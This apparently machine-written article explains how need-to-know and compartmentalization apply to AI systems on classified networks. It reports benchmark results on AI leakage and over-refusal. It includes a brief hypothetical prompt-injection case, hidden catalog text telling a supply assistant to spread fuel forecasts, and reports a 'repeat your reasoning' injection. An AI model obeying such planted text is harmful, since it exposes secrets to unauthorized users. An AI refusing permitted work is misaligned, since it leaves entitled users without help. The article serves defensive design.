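# Need-to-Know and Compartmentalization for AI Systems in Classified and Strategic Settings

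## What is need-to-know, and how does it apply to an AI system?

Need-to-know is the rule that a person with a security clearance gets only the classified information their assigned task requires. For the most sensitive material, officials usually enforce this rule through compartmentalization. They divide secrets into named sets, called compartments, and admit people to each set separately. Both practices are older than computers, and their main purpose is to limit damage. If a spy or a careless employee gives away everything they know, a government that has followed the rule loses only some of its secrets.

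The rule was developed for people handling paper documents. In the 2020s governments began to run large language models on their classified networks. These programs learn from huge amounts of text to write answers and carry out tasks. One model can serve thousands of users with different permissions, and copies of the information it processes can end up in several places. Officials applying need-to-know to such a system therefore have to decide which information goes in, for which user, and where it stays afterward. They have to make these decisions even when nobody doubts that the system is reliable.

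### Levels, clearances and compartments

The United States has three levels of classification. Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, defines them by the harm that officials could reasonably expect from disclosure: damage to national security for Confidential, serious damage for Secret, and exceptionally grave damage for Top Secret. Everything else is unclassified, although the government restricts a good deal of it as controlled unclassified information.

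A clearance is an official finding that a person is eligible to see information up to a given level. It follows a background investigation into matters such as foreign contacts, debts and past conduct. A clearance alone doesn't entitle its holder to see any particular document. The same executive order also requires a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need-to-know. For example, an officer who buys tanks for the Army has no claim to read Top Secret cables about North Korea, even with a Top Secret clearance. More than a million people hold Top Secret clearances, so requiring only a clearance would do little to limit access.

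For most classified documents, the person holding the document decides whether someone who asks for it has a need to know. For the most sensitive material, the government decides in advance by setting up a formal compartment with a list of approved people, each of whom receives a briefing and usually signs a separate agreement.

Sensitive compartmented information (SCI) is classified information about intelligence sources, methods or analysis, held in compartments of this kind. The marking SI, for example, covers intelligence from intercepted communications, and TK covers certain intelligence from satellites. A document marked TOP SECRET//SI/TK is open only to people with a Top Secret clearance and admission to both compartments. SCI is a restriction separate from the classification level, and some of it is only Secret, though it is often mistaken for a level above Top Secret.

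Special access programs (SAPs) work similarly outside the intelligence control systems. They often cover a new weapon or a sensitive operation, and their access rules are stricter than those for other information at the same classification level. The government does not acknowledge that some exist.

Restricted Data is a legal category established by the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 rather than by an executive order. It covers the design, manufacture and use of nuclear weapons, the production of the special nuclear material that goes into them, and the use of that material to produce energy. Such information is Restricted Data from the moment it exists, without any official's decision, so lawyers call it "born secret". The Department of Energy grants its own clearances for it, known as Q and L.

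### The lattice rule

Once several people shared one computer, somebody had to turn these rules into something a machine could check. David Elliott Bell and Leonard LaPadula did so in 1973 at MITRE, a research organization working for the US Air Force. In their model every user and every file carries a label with two parts, a level and a set of compartments. One label dominates another if its level is at least as high and its set contains every compartment in the other's set. In symbols, for levels L and compartment sets C:

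(L₁, C₁) dominates (L₂, C₂) exactly when L₁ ≥ L₂ and C₁ ⊇ C₂.

A fictional example shows how this works. Suppose that a navy runs a supply assistant, an AI system that reads orders for fuel, food and spare parts, predicts shortages and drafts new orders for the depots. It does not receive submarine patrol schedules. The navy's files include these three kinds:

- supply orders, labeled (Secret, { }), with no compartment;
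- patrol schedules, labeled (Top Secret, {PATROL});
- fault reports on a new sonar, labeled (Secret, {SONAR}).

A patrol planner with the label (Top Secret, {PATROL}) can read the schedules and the supply orders because the planner's label dominates both. The planner cannot read the sonar reports, even though Top Secret is higher than Secret, because the planner's set lacks SONAR. A sonar engineer at (Secret, {SONAR}) cannot read the patrol schedules either. Neither person's label dominates the other's, regardless of seniority.

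Bell and LaPadula's first rule is that a user may read a file only if the user's label dominates the file's. Their second rule is that a program reading at one label may write only to files whose label dominates that one. The first rule alone would let a program working on patrol schedules copy them into an ordinary supply file, where anyone with a Secret clearance could open them.

Under the highest-label principle, when a program combines data, the result takes the highest level among its inputs and all of their compartments. A report that draws on supply orders and sonar faults is (Secret, {SONAR}). If it also draws on a patrol schedule, it becomes (Top Secret, {PATROL, SONAR}), and neither the planner nor the engineer may read it, even though each supplied part of it. In 1976 the computer scientist Dorothy Denning described such labels as a lattice, which means that any two labels have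 a smallest label that dominates both and a largest label that both dominate. This largest label has the lower of the two levels and only the compartments that both labels share. For the planner and the engineer, it is (Secret, { }), the label of the supply orders. If the two question an assistant together at one screen, it may use only supply orders.

Under this principle, an AI system's output can carry a higher label than its content warrants. Suppose that the supply assistant did read one patrol schedule and then drafted an order for potatoes. The order may contain nothing about patrols, but software usually cannot establish that, so the order automatically becomes Top Secret and belongs to PATROL until an authorized person reviews it and lowers the label. The highest label among the files read is also only a minimum, because a combination of files can reveal more than any of them does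 alone. Officials may then classify the combination above all of its parts, which is called classification by compilation.

The lattice also leaves out the informal part of need-to-know. Two people admitted to PATROL do not automatically need each other's files. Bell and LaPadula handled this with a table listing which files each user may open. A request must pass both this check and the comparison of labels.

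### Four security modes

The label rules define what a computer should prevent. The importance of the computer enforcing them correctly depends on who else uses the system, and US security directives of the 1970s and 1980s sorted systems into four modes on that basis. Newer risk-management rules have largely replaced the modes as formal categories, but engineers still use the terms.

| Mode | Clearance for everything on the system | Admission to every compartment on it | Need-to-know for everything on it |
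|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated | All users | All users | All users |
| System high | All users | All users | Not all users |
| Compartmented | All users | Not all users | Not all users |
| Multilevel | Not all users | Not all users | Not all users |

In dedicated mode, a mix-up between two users does little harm, since either could have read the other's material anyway. A small team that analyzes one program with its own copy of a model works in dedicated mode. In system-high mode, a mix-up breaks need-to-know, but the information still reaches only people with the right clearance and compartments. SIPRNet, the Pentagon's main network for Secret data, is essentially a system-high network, and the fictional supply assistant runs on one like it. All users have Secret clearances, but a clerk who orders food for one base doesn't need to read every ship's engine-parts orders.

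Compartmented mode relies more on the software, because an error can expose SONAR material to someone never admitted to SONAR. Multilevel mode relies on it the most, because the software may be the only thing preventing a user with no more than a Secret clearance from seeing a Top Secret file. For decades, few systems have received approval to run this way. An AI model that serves everyone from one shared pool of documents is in one of these two modes, whatever its operators call it, as soon as the pool contains anything that some users aren't allowed to see.

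### Where an AI system holds information

An AI system can store a secret in more places than a person, who keeps it in memory and perhaps in a notebook. Need-to-know has to cover every place the system can store it.

A model's weights are the numbers, set in training, that determine how it responds. A model can repeat facts and sometimes whole passages from its training text. Training on classified data differs from other decisions about access because every user draws on the same weights, and an operator cannot locate a fact in them and delete it like a file.

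A model's context is the text and other data it receives for one task, such as standing instructions, the user's question, a pasted document, and the conversation so far. The context doesn't change the model's weights, and it disappears when the task ends unless another part of the system has saved it. Much of it may come from a document store through retrieval, in which software searches the store and places the results in the context before the model answers. The search index needs the same protection as the documents because it often represents each passage's meaning as a list of numbers, and researchers have reconstructed short texts from such lists.

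Some systems also have a memory, which consists of notes saved from one session and loaded into later ones. Logs record questions, answers and actions so that administrators can investigate faults and misuse, so a log may be the most complete collection of secrets in the installation. Outputs such as answers, drafts and files leave the system with whatever label someone gives them. Connected tools such as e-mail, databases and ordering software let the model fetch information that no user pasted in, and they keep their own records.

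Products already in use have most of these parts. GenAI.mil is the Pentagon's AI platform for sensitive unclassified work. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) quotes a Pentagon description of its version of ChatGPT as built around "chat, files, projects, and custom GPTs". The last three are ways of keeping material beyond a single question. GenAI.mil's tools are more limited. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports an official's complaint in September 2026 that the platform had no interface for other programs and could not work inside an e-mail inbox. These limits make it less useful, but they also leave fewer routes for information to get in or out.

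Safety controls can add another place where classified information is processed. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* describes a "safety stack" that the company runs, which includes programs called classifiers that check for forbidden uses. A classifier has to process a classified conversation to check it, so it needs the same approval as the model.

From here on, a trusted system is an AI system that is approved for the data it handles and believed to follow its instructions. Such a system may still leak. Bell and LaPadula used "trusted" more narrowly, for a program exempt from the writing rule because its reviewers are satisfied that it will not misuse the exemption. The AI systems called trusted here have no such exemption.

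An official authorizes an AI system to run on a given network with given data, rather than granting the model a clearance, and each user must have a clearance and a need-to-know. Information may pass through the system to a user only if the system's label and the user's label both dominate the information's label. The supply assistant has approval for (Secret, { }). When the patrol planner uses it, the planner's higher label does not raise the assistant's, so the planner may not paste in a patrol schedule to ask how much fuel the boats will need. If the planner does so anyway, the schedule is immediately in the context and very likely in the log, on a network where it does not belong. Security officers call this a spill, and they have to find and remove every copy even though the assistant did not malfunction.

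### Models on US classified networks

The Defense Department rates cloud computing environments by Impact Level. GenAI.mil runs at Level 5, the highest rating for sensitive unclassified data. Level 6 covers data up to Secret, according to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026), and officials use Level 7 for environments above Secret.

Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, reached Level 6 through a November 2024 arrangement with Palantir, a data-analysis contractor, and the cloud provider Amazon Web Services. Axios' *Anthropic, Palantir, Amazon team up on defense AI* (2024) reported that officials would get Claude through one of Palantir's most strictly vetted systems, which Amazon hosted. Anthropic had made the weights, Palantir ran the platform, and Amazon ran the underlying machines. The military later used Claude to analyze intelligence in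 Palantir's Maven Smart System. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, afterward told reporters that relying on only one model had been a mistake, no matter who supplied it.

The arrangement broke down in early 2026. Anthropic wanted contract terms barring its models from use in mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous lethal weapons, while the Pentagon insisted on "all lawful purposes", as Vincent recounts. On February 27 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phaseout, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the company would be labeled a supply chain risk, according to WBHM's *President Trump bans Anthropic from use in government systems*. Janes' *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs* reports that Anthropic received the formal letter on March 4. A day later the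 Pentagon declared the designation "effective immediately", a step that Fortune's *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) called unprecedented.

The dispute was over permitted uses, not leaked secrets. A federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation by two votes to one on September 25, and the majority accepted Hegseth's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The Pentagon was asking whether the model would do what commanders wanted. Need-to-know is about which information the model should be given, and it can still be wrong to give a patrol schedule to a model that obeys every lawful order.

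Other suppliers moved in quickly. OpenAI accepted the "all lawful purposes" wording, but kept its models in the cloud and under its own safety controls. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* names eight companies that are to provide AI at Levels 6 and 7: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026), from Senator Warren's office, dates the announcement to May 1, 2026, and notes that SpaceX now includes xAI, the developer of the Grok models.

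The Pentagon had aimed to remove Claude by the end of August but missed the date because Claude ran inside several systems, according to 정 (2026) in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, a South Korean report that draws on the BBC. On September 10 Michael said the transition was about 90% complete, with the Maven work already moved. By October 5 the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools, according to the BBC report in Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026).

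The Pentagon had designated Anthropic under two different laws. In August a federal district judge ruled for the company under one of them, calling the government's actions "illegal and baseless", as Vincent reported. The September decision concerned the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, and Anthropic asked the court on October 13 to rehear that case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, published November 20, Morse (2026) still treated the request as open and thought the full court would probably grant it. As of December 2026, the Pentagon's classified AI work uses other companies' models, and the legal basis for excluding Claude is still in dispute.

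Of the department's roughly 3 million personnel, 1.7 million have used the unclassified platform GenAI.mil, and about half a million use generative AI nearly every day, according to figures that James Mazol, a deputy under secretary of defense, gave in September 2026. Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*, also quotes Mazol on the department's plans to extend the most advanced models to SIPRNet, the Top Secret network JWICS, and special access programs. The intelligence agencies have their own AI directive, Intelligence Community Directive 505.

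## Why withhold anything from a system that is trusted?

Need-to-know limits what officers can see even after they have been trusted with a clearance. Honest officers lose laptops, talk to the wrong people and fall for tricks, but they cannot give away what they never learned. The same reasoning applies to a trusted AI system. Its good record is evidence of what it will try to do, but secrecy also depends on who uses the system, what text reaches it, who can copy its files, and how well it judges what each person should hear.

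### How a trusted system can leak

An officer who knows many secrets deals with a limited circle of colleagues, but a shared assistant may answer thousands of people, any of whom may be careless or disloyal. German (2026), in *These startups are racing to make AI safe*, quotes Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst who now runs the data company Unstructured. Raymond describes an analyst who covers Iraq and has no business reading reports from covert sources on Chinese military technology. If every assistant at the agency had all the agency's secrets, that analyst could ask for the real names of sources in Asia. "Compartmentalization goes out the window," Raymond said. The assistant would reveal the names without disobeying anyone, because it would be answering a cleared employee's question.

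Developers have also built most models to serve one person at a time. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu et al., 2026) found that the chat interfaces it tested had no separate roles for different people. Messages from an engineer and a personnel director reached the model as one block of text with names attached, and the model had to work out who was asking and what that person was allowed to know.

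Text inside a document can also redirect the system, which security researchers call prompt injection. A language model receives its instructions and documents as one stream of text, so it can mistake a sentence in a document for an instruction. Suppose someone at a parts supplier hides text in a catalog telling the fictional supply assistant to copy the navy's fuel forecasts into every new order. The assistant might comply, and clerks at every depot would then see the forecasts. The attacker only needs a way to get a document onto the network, not an account on it. If the assistant doesn't have the patrol schedule, though, a hidden instruction can't make it reveal the schedule.

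A model's weights, logs and saved notes are files, so they can be copied in a way that a person's memory cannot. A thief who takes the weights of a model trained on secrets can question the copy for as long as they like, on a machine that the owner cannot monitor. *Baseline Security Controls*, a list of recommended protections from the US research organization RAND, covers discarded hardware because someone could recover weights or sensitive data from it. The list also recommends backups that nobody can alter, especially for logs. These backups help investigators but also preserve any secret that enters a log by mistake.

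Even without an attack or theft, the system may misjudge who should know what and include a true and useful detail in a message to someone who should not have it.

### Two hundred users and twenty compartments

A simple calculation shows how much it matters that many people reach many secrets through one system. Suppose, purely for illustration, that an agency has 20 compartments, each equally damaging to lose, and 200 users. Suppose also that each user has a 0.1% chance of causing a leak in a year, and that a leak exposes everything the user can reach.

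If every user can reach all 20 compartments through one assistant, the chance that at least one user causes a leak is

1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.181, or about 18%.

Any leak exposes everything, so the expected loss is 20 × 0.181, or about 3.6 compartments a year.

Now suppose that the agency gives each compartment ten users of its own. The chance that a particular compartment leaks is

1 − 0.999¹⁰ ≈ 0.00996, or about 1%.

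The expected loss is 20 × 0.00996, or about 0.2 compartments a year. The chance of a leak somewhere in the agency is still 18%, because the same 200 people are as fallible as before. But each leaker can now expose only one compartment.

Both results assume that users leak independently and that all compartments are worth the same. The table gives the expected yearly loss when these assumptions change, where the agency's secrets total 20 units.

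| Assumption | Everyone reaches all 20 | Ten users per compartment |
|---|---|---|
| Independent leaks, equal damage | 3.6 | 0.20 |
| All 200 users leak together or none do | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| An added 1% chance that one flaw exposes everything | 3.8 | 0.40 |
| One compartment is worth as much as the other 19 combined | 3.6 | 0.20 |

Dividing the users gains nothing if the same trick would fool all of them at once, because everything leaks under either arrangement. A flaw in software that all the compartments share also reduces the benefit of dividing them, because it doubles the loss from the divided assistant while hardly changing the loss from the shared one. Separate permissions on one common system may therefore protect less than the basic figure suggests.

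If some compartments would cause more damage than others, the totals don't change as long as each compartment has the same number of users, but the choice of which compartments are worth withholding does. Suppose one of the twenty compartments accounts for half of the possible damage. The agency can remove that compartment from the shared assistant and limit it to its own ten users, which cuts the expected loss from 3.6 units to 1.9, half of the possible reduction.

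### Tests of whether models keep secrets

Operators could give a shared assistant everything if it reliably told each person only what that person should hear. Researchers have tested this ability mostly with personal information, using the theory of contextual integrity, which the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004. The theory holds that a flow of information respects privacy if it suits its context, meaning the social setting rather than the text a model receives. A doctor may properly send a diagnosis to a specialist but not to the patient's employer. Need-to-know works similarly, since a planner may read a patrol schedule but a food clerk may not.

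*CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) notes that GPT-4 revealed private information inappropriately 39% of the time in an earlier test, ConfAIde (2023). Tests from that time often involved a single secret. For CIMemories, the researchers invented ten people with about 147 recorded facts each. They gave a model one person's facts and asked it to write messages for about 46 purposes, such as applying for a loan. On average, a task required about 7 of the facts, and about 84 were inappropriate to share. An AI model labeled the facts from the perspective of three attitudes to privacy, and the researchers scored only the facts on which all three agreed.

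Each model tried every task five times, and a fact counted as a violation if it appeared even once where it did not belong. The violation rates were 15% for GPT-4o, 25% for GPT-5, 44% for Claude Sonnet 4, and 69% for Qwen-3 32B, an open model from Alibaba. GPT-4o had the lowest rate but also conveyed the smallest share of the necessary facts, 44%. GPT-5 often chose the right subject but not the right details. In messages to a financial aid office, it included 82% of the financial facts the office needed and 14% of those it did not need.

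Violations also built up with use. GPT-5's violation rate was 0.1% after one task, 9.6% after 40 tasks, and 25.1% when it did each of the 40 tasks five times. The arithmetic is similar to that for the 200 users. If a fact has probability p of leaking in one attempt, its probability of leaking at least once in n independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, so a model that passes a single check may still leak a lot over a year.

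Researchers have also tested agents, which read e-mail, calendars and documents and then act for the user. Goel and Gurevych (2026), in *Capable but Careless*, gave 15 agents 117 everyday requests, with no attacker involved. Twelve agents leaked information in more than half of the scenarios. Gemini 3.1 Pro included all the required information in 97% of cases but leaked something in 98%. Claude Opus 4.7 included all the required information in 81% and leaked in 14%, which shows that an agent can be both useful and fairly discreet. GPT-5.4 leaked in only 19%, but it refused 42% of the requests. Even Opus 4.7 made plain mistakes. When a user asked it to send someone a status update from a to-do list, it sent all twelve items, including errands to the vet and the dry cleaner. Goel and Gurevych had selected scenarios that made other models leak, so their rates are better for comparing agents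 than for predicting leaks in ordinary use.

*AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 agents on 936 tasks, with requests worded to encourage oversharing, such as asking for a briefing that needed no other documents. The share of tasks with a leak ranged from 32.5% for Claude Opus 5 in Anthropic's Claude Code to 94.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash in Google's agent software. Running each task five times raised that share by 4 to 19 percentage points. The agents were much better at protecting information that looks sensitive, leaking credit card details 17% of the time and personal preferences 85% of the time. This is a bad sign for need-to-know, because compartmented information can look routine. A classification marking might help an agent recognize it, but these tests used personal data and did not try markings.

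Yang and colleagues came closer to an official setting. In one of their tests, an assistant guards data such as a salary database while authorized and unauthorized people question it for ten rounds, sometimes with false claims of authority. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99.9 out of 100 for keeping the data from unauthorized people, but only 60.4 for helping authorized ones. GLM-5.3, an open Chinese model, had the best balance, scoring 98.1 for secrecy and 92.9 for helpfulness. Claude Sonnet 5's secrecy score fell from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 by the tenth.

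Giving each person a private session did not reliably prevent leaks. GPT-5.2 leaked nothing when several users were present, but when Yang and colleagues reran the same attacks with only the attacker present, it leaked the secret in 32% of them. The secret was still in the model's context during these private sessions.

Better instructions help, although researchers disagree about how much usefulness is lost. Mireshghallah and colleagues found that cautious wording made GPT-5 withhold necessary facts along with inappropriate ones. Goel and Gurevych had more success telling agents to name the recipient, and what was appropriate for that recipient, before writing. Averaged over three models, this cut the leak rate among attempted tasks from 52% to 16% and raised the share of outputs with all the required information from 63% to 86%. *PrivacyFlow* (2026) reports that a similar planning step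 reduced privacy failures by 53 to 80%, with a loss of usefulness that varied by model. Goel and Gurevych also tried having a separate model edit each draft, which reduced leaks but deleted so much that only 23% of outputs still had the required information.

Later changes to a model can undo its discretion. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) describes a model that, after fine-tuning for helpfulness, brought up an inheritance dispute in a visa application. An agency that fine-tunes an approved model can't assume that earlier test results still hold.

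### Secrets in the reasoning

Many current models write out intermediate reasoning, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. Users may never see the trace, but the system can store it, and it may contain a secret that the answer leaves out.

In *Leaky Thoughts*, Green, Gubri and colleagues (2025) gave models a fictional person's profile and asked whether they would share details such as the person's age while booking a restaurant or a medical appointment. They told the models to write placeholders in their reasoning instead of the real data. Most models did so in about 1% of traces or fewer, and the best, DeepSeek-R1, in about 5%. Between 19% and 78% of traces contained real data, depending on the model. In most of the leaking traces the researchers examined by hand, the model had simply recalled the detail it was asked about.

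These traces don't always stay hidden. On average, about 5.5% of answers contained reasoning that belonged in the trace. Green and colleagues also tested a basic form of prompt injection, ending the prompt with an instruction to repeat the reasoning. In about a quarter of cases, this revealed at least one private detail that a similar attack on the model's standing instructions had not. Longer reasoning made the models more careful in their answers but less careful in their traces. Replacing private details in the trace before the model answered improved discretion by about 3 percentage points on average but reduced usefulness by 8.

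Green and colleagues tested only open models, but the problem also occurs in other models. In *Evaluating Language Model Reasoning about Confidential Information* (2025), Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash almost never gave a password to someone who failed to meet the conditions for receiving it, but the password often appeared in the reasoning summaries that Google supplies to developers. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (2025) reports that turning on reasoning in four models lowered the leak rate of their final answers from 89% to 81%, but that some reasoning traces contained sensitive conclusions that the answers left out.

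Newer models show the same pattern. *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (2026) covers four model families that had to protect records about other people. Protected information appeared only in the reasoning in 3% to 49% of complete replies, depending on the model. A small Qwen3 model leaked records in 55% of its answers with reasoning off and 42% with reasoning on, but with reasoning on, 65% of its replies exposed a record in the reasoning, the answer or both. Telling the models to keep personal data out of their reasoning made no significant difference for any of them. An operator who checks only the answers would miss the exposures in the reasoning, but saving the reasoning for inspection also stores the protected information it contains.

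### Logging and per-user access

There is a serious case for giving a trusted system more information. Emily Harding, another former CIA analyst, told German that an assistant with too much data knows too much, but "you don't feed it enough and then it can't do its job." Later sections cover the drawbacks of withholding. Another argument for sharing more is that operators can supervise an AI system in ways they cannot supervise a person, and can limit what it shows each user.

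An AI assistant's log can cover every exchange, whereas an agency cannot record everything an analyst reads, remembers and says. The log may deter misuse, and after a leak it can show which secrets a user obtained. But it usually reveals a disclosure only after it has happened, and it doesn't record what the user does with an answer away from the screen. Someone also has to read the log, and that person needs access to every compartment it covers.

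In the earlier example, logging and its deterrent effect would have to prevent 95% of leaks for the shared assistant's expected loss to be no higher than the divided arrangement's. That would reduce the risk from all 200 users to the risk from ten. Logs that only help reconstruct a leak afterward don't change the expected loss.

Tying access to each user is a stronger answer. In the systems that German describes, an assistant searches only a library of documents that the analyst may read. An analyst who covers Iraq gets nothing on China, because the library has no documents on China and the model never trained on any. These systems often erase the questions and answers when the session ends. Limiting the library withholds information from the model separately for each user, and it works because software outside the model decides what the model receives.

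Leaving that decision to the model works much less well. *GateMem* (2026) tests an assistant whose memory many people share. The assistant knows for certain who is asking and has the access rules. With the whole record in its context, GPT-5.4 still broke those rules in 34% of the office access tests and 10% of the medical ones. When the system used the requester's identity and the rules to filter what it retrieved, the office rate fell to 20%, while the medical rate barely changed, at about 11%. The share of permitted medical questions answered correctly also fell, from 91% to 37%.

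The 200-user example can include an imperfect check. Suppose that each user is entitled to one compartment, and that a user who causes a leak gets past the check to any other given compartment with probability f. The expected loss is then

20 × [1 − 0.999¹⁰ × (1 − 0.001f)¹⁹⁰].

If the check fails one time in a hundred, the loss is about 0.24 compartments a year, close to the 0.20 of complete separation. If it fails one time in five, roughly the rate in GateMem's filtered office tests, the loss is about 0.94. For most material, a dependable check therefore makes further withholding redundant. A later section examines how dependable the checks are in deployed products.

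Some routes bypass the check. Per-user permissions cannot protect a fact held in the shared weights. An administrator or intruder with control of the whole installation may reach every library and the logs at once. For a few secrets, even a good check may not be enough. A check with a failure rate of one in a hundred raises each compartment's yearly chance of leaking by about a fifth, from 1.0% to 1.2%. An agency might accept that increase for supply orders but not for a list of its covert sources, whose lives could depend on its secrecy.

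## Which kinds of information are the strongest candidates for withholding?

The strongest candidates for withholding are the few secrets that even a dependable check on each user wouldn't protect well enough, and secrets the AI system doesn't need. The US government doesn't appear to have published a list of information that officials must keep from AI systems, but officials can start from its public rules about which people may see most kinds of secrets. Those rules are meant for people, though, and an AI system can often do its task with something less than the secret itself.

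### Four criteria

Four questions help to decide whether an item belongs in an AI system:

- **Damage:** How much harm would follow if an adversary learned it?
- **Repair:** Could the government undo the harm, for example by changing a password?
- **Need:** How much worse would the system do its task without the item?
- **Substitute:** Would something less sensitive serve nearly as well?

A simple formula connects them. Let b be the benefit of giving the system the real item instead of the best substitute. Let p be the added probability of a leak, and let D be the damage from a leak after any repair. Giving the system the item is worthwhile only if

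b > p × D.

Officials can rarely put numbers on these quantities, but the formula shows why damage alone shouldn't decide whether to withhold an item. If a substitute works just as well, the benefit b is zero, and the system should not have the item even if a leak would do only modest harm. When the system is useless without the item, b may be large enough to justify some risk. If the damage would be 10,000 times the benefit, the added chance of a leak has to be below 1 in 10,000, which might be achievable on an isolated network with thirty users but not on one with thousands.

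US intelligence agencies already apply a similar test when an officer asks for another agency's information. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees those agencies, set out the procedure in its 2009 guidance, *Sensitive Review Board and Information Sharing Dispute Resolution Process*. The official responsible for the information, called a steward, normally has to accept the officer's account of why they need it. The steward may refuse on security grounds only by giving "specific, articulable facts" showing that the risk significantly outweighs the officer's need. If the officer can't have everything, reviewers may offer "partial, sanitized, or minimized content". Official practice therefore already covers damage, need and substitutes, but it doesn't treat repair as a separate question.

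### Substitutes for the secret itself

A pseudonym works when the system has to connect facts about a person but doesn't need the person's identity. An analyst's AI assistant may need to take into account that six reports came from the same source, that four proved correct, and that the source works in a foreign ministry. The records can attach these facts to the label SOURCE-17, while a separate file that the assistant can't open links the label to a name. Other details can still identify the source, however. If a report describes a meeting that only three people attended, an editor has to remove the meeting as well as the name.

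Intelligence agencies have long produced a similar substitute for whole reports, called a tearline. A tearline is a portion of a report that officials have approved for disclosure (National Intelligence University, 2024). It gives readers a warning they can act on without exposing the sources and methods behind it. An AI system could receive the tearline instead of the full report.

A range can replace an exact figure. The fictional supply assistant doesn't need the submarine patrol schedule to stock a depot. A patrol planner could tell it to expect demand for 300 to 500 tons of fuel in March, if an authorized official has approved releasing that range at the assistant's level. Ordering 500 tons would cover the demand but could leave up to 200 tons unused. A narrower range would reduce the waste but reveal more about the patrols.

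When an AI system only needs a yes or a no, a separate service can hold the secret, compare a proposal with it, and return only the answer. Arms-control specialists have designed equipment on this principle. In the Trilateral Initiative (1996–2002), the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on instruments that would measure plutonium in a sealed container but show inspectors only a green or red light, because the full measurements could reveal a weapon's design.

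Repeated questions can defeat such a service. Each well-chosen yes-or-no question halves the remaining possibilities, so ten questions can identify any whole number from 1 to 1,000 (2¹⁰ = 1,024). The service therefore has to limit the total number of questions it answers about each secret across all users.

Cryptographic keys can be withheld from an AI system with almost no loss of function, because a separate device can use them on the system's behalf. A digital signature proves who sent a message and that nobody has altered it. Making a signature requires a private key, but anyone can check it with the matching public key. A device called a hardware security module stores the private key, signs messages the AI system sends it, and returns only the signatures. An attacker who controls the system could still ask the device to sign a false order, so either the device needs fixed limits on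 what it will sign or a person must approve each request.

### Three levels of access

Officials can withhold information to different degrees, and it helps to make three decisions separately.

- **Never:** No AI model receives the item in its weights, its context or its search index. It works with a substitute or without the information.
- **Dedicated enclave:** An enclave is a separate, secured network or computing environment approved for particular data. A model inside it may use the item, and everyone who uses that model has admission to the information.
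- **Per task:** The item enters a model's context for one task, for a user who is entitled to it. The system doesn't save it to memory, any log that records it carries the same restrictions, and nobody trains a model on it.

An enclave mainly lowers p, the chance of a leak. It does little to justify giving the system an item it doesn't need, because even a small risk is too much when the benefit is zero.

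### Secrets to keep from every AI system

The true names of human sources are the clearest case, because the harm from exposing them can be irreversible. The CIA officer Aldrich Ames, arrested in 1994, sold Moscow the identities of Soviet officials who were secretly working for the United States, and the Soviet government executed about ten of them. Names are also easy to leak. The Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Information* points out that an agent's identity fits in a short document and that a person can memorize it. An assistant could reveal a name in a single sentence, so limits on bulk downloads would not prevent the leak.

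The Intelligence Identities Protection Act of 1982 makes it a crime to knowingly reveal a covert agent's identity, and many reports from human sources carry their own compartment marking, HCS. Analysts rarely need a source's name, and a pseudonym is usually enough. The agency that runs the source needs the name for some tasks, such as checking whether a hostile service has recorded the source's travel. That check doesn't require a language model, because a conventional database program can compare two lists of names and return a yes or no.

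Cryptographic keys do not belong in an AI system either, even though the government can replace them. John Walker, a US Navy communications specialist, sold key lists to the Soviet Union from the late 1960s until his arrest in 1985. New keys protected later messages, but anyone who had recorded the old traffic could still read it. Federal law makes it a crime to disclose classified information about codes and cipher systems, and military rules generally require two authorized people to handle Top Secret keys together. An AI system does not need the key itself if a device can encrypt, decrypt or sign for it, and the same is true of most passwords.

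Crews use nuclear launch codes to check that an order is genuine and, for some weapons, to unlock the weapon. The Joint Chiefs of Staff have a separate policy for these codes and their associated devices, which are together called positive control material. Commanders could quickly replace codes they knew had leaked, but an undiscovered leak might help someone forge an order or block a real one. An AI system can help with planning, warning or crew training without being able to authenticate an order, so it needs neither the codes nor a substitute for them.

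### Secrets for a dedicated enclave

Nuclear weapons design is the hardest category, because both the potential damage and the need for the information are very high. Disclosure of a working design to another government can't be undone, and even a design from the 1950s could help a country build its first bomb. The Atomic Energy Act makes this information Restricted Data, and the Department of Energy divides weapon data into "Sigma" categories that require separate approval. Sigma 14, for example, covers weaknesses that could let someone set off a weapon without authorization. An AI system that studies how warheads age may have no substitute for much of the data, but it doesn't need everything labeled Restricted Data and can usually do without the Sigma 14 material.

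Nuclear war plans also belong in an enclave. The Joint Chiefs protect the most sensitive parts under a category called Nuclear Command and Control–Extremely Sensitive Information. Planners can rewrite a plan after a leak, but this takes time, and many of the targets and weapons will stay the same. A system that helps build the plan needs access to it, but one that orders spare parts for bombers needs only the quantities and dates.

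A submarine's position loses its value more quickly. If the boat moves away at 5 knots in an unknown direction, it could be anywhere within 5 nautical miles after an hour and 120 after a day. The area an enemy must search grows from about 79 to about 45,000 square nautical miles. A patrol schedule keeps its value longer because it gives positions in advance, and a collection of old schedules can reveal a navy's habits. No public US rule appears to deal with submarine positions alone, although the government may classify them as information about military operations. Patrol planners could use an AI system in their own enclave, and other systems could work with ranges.

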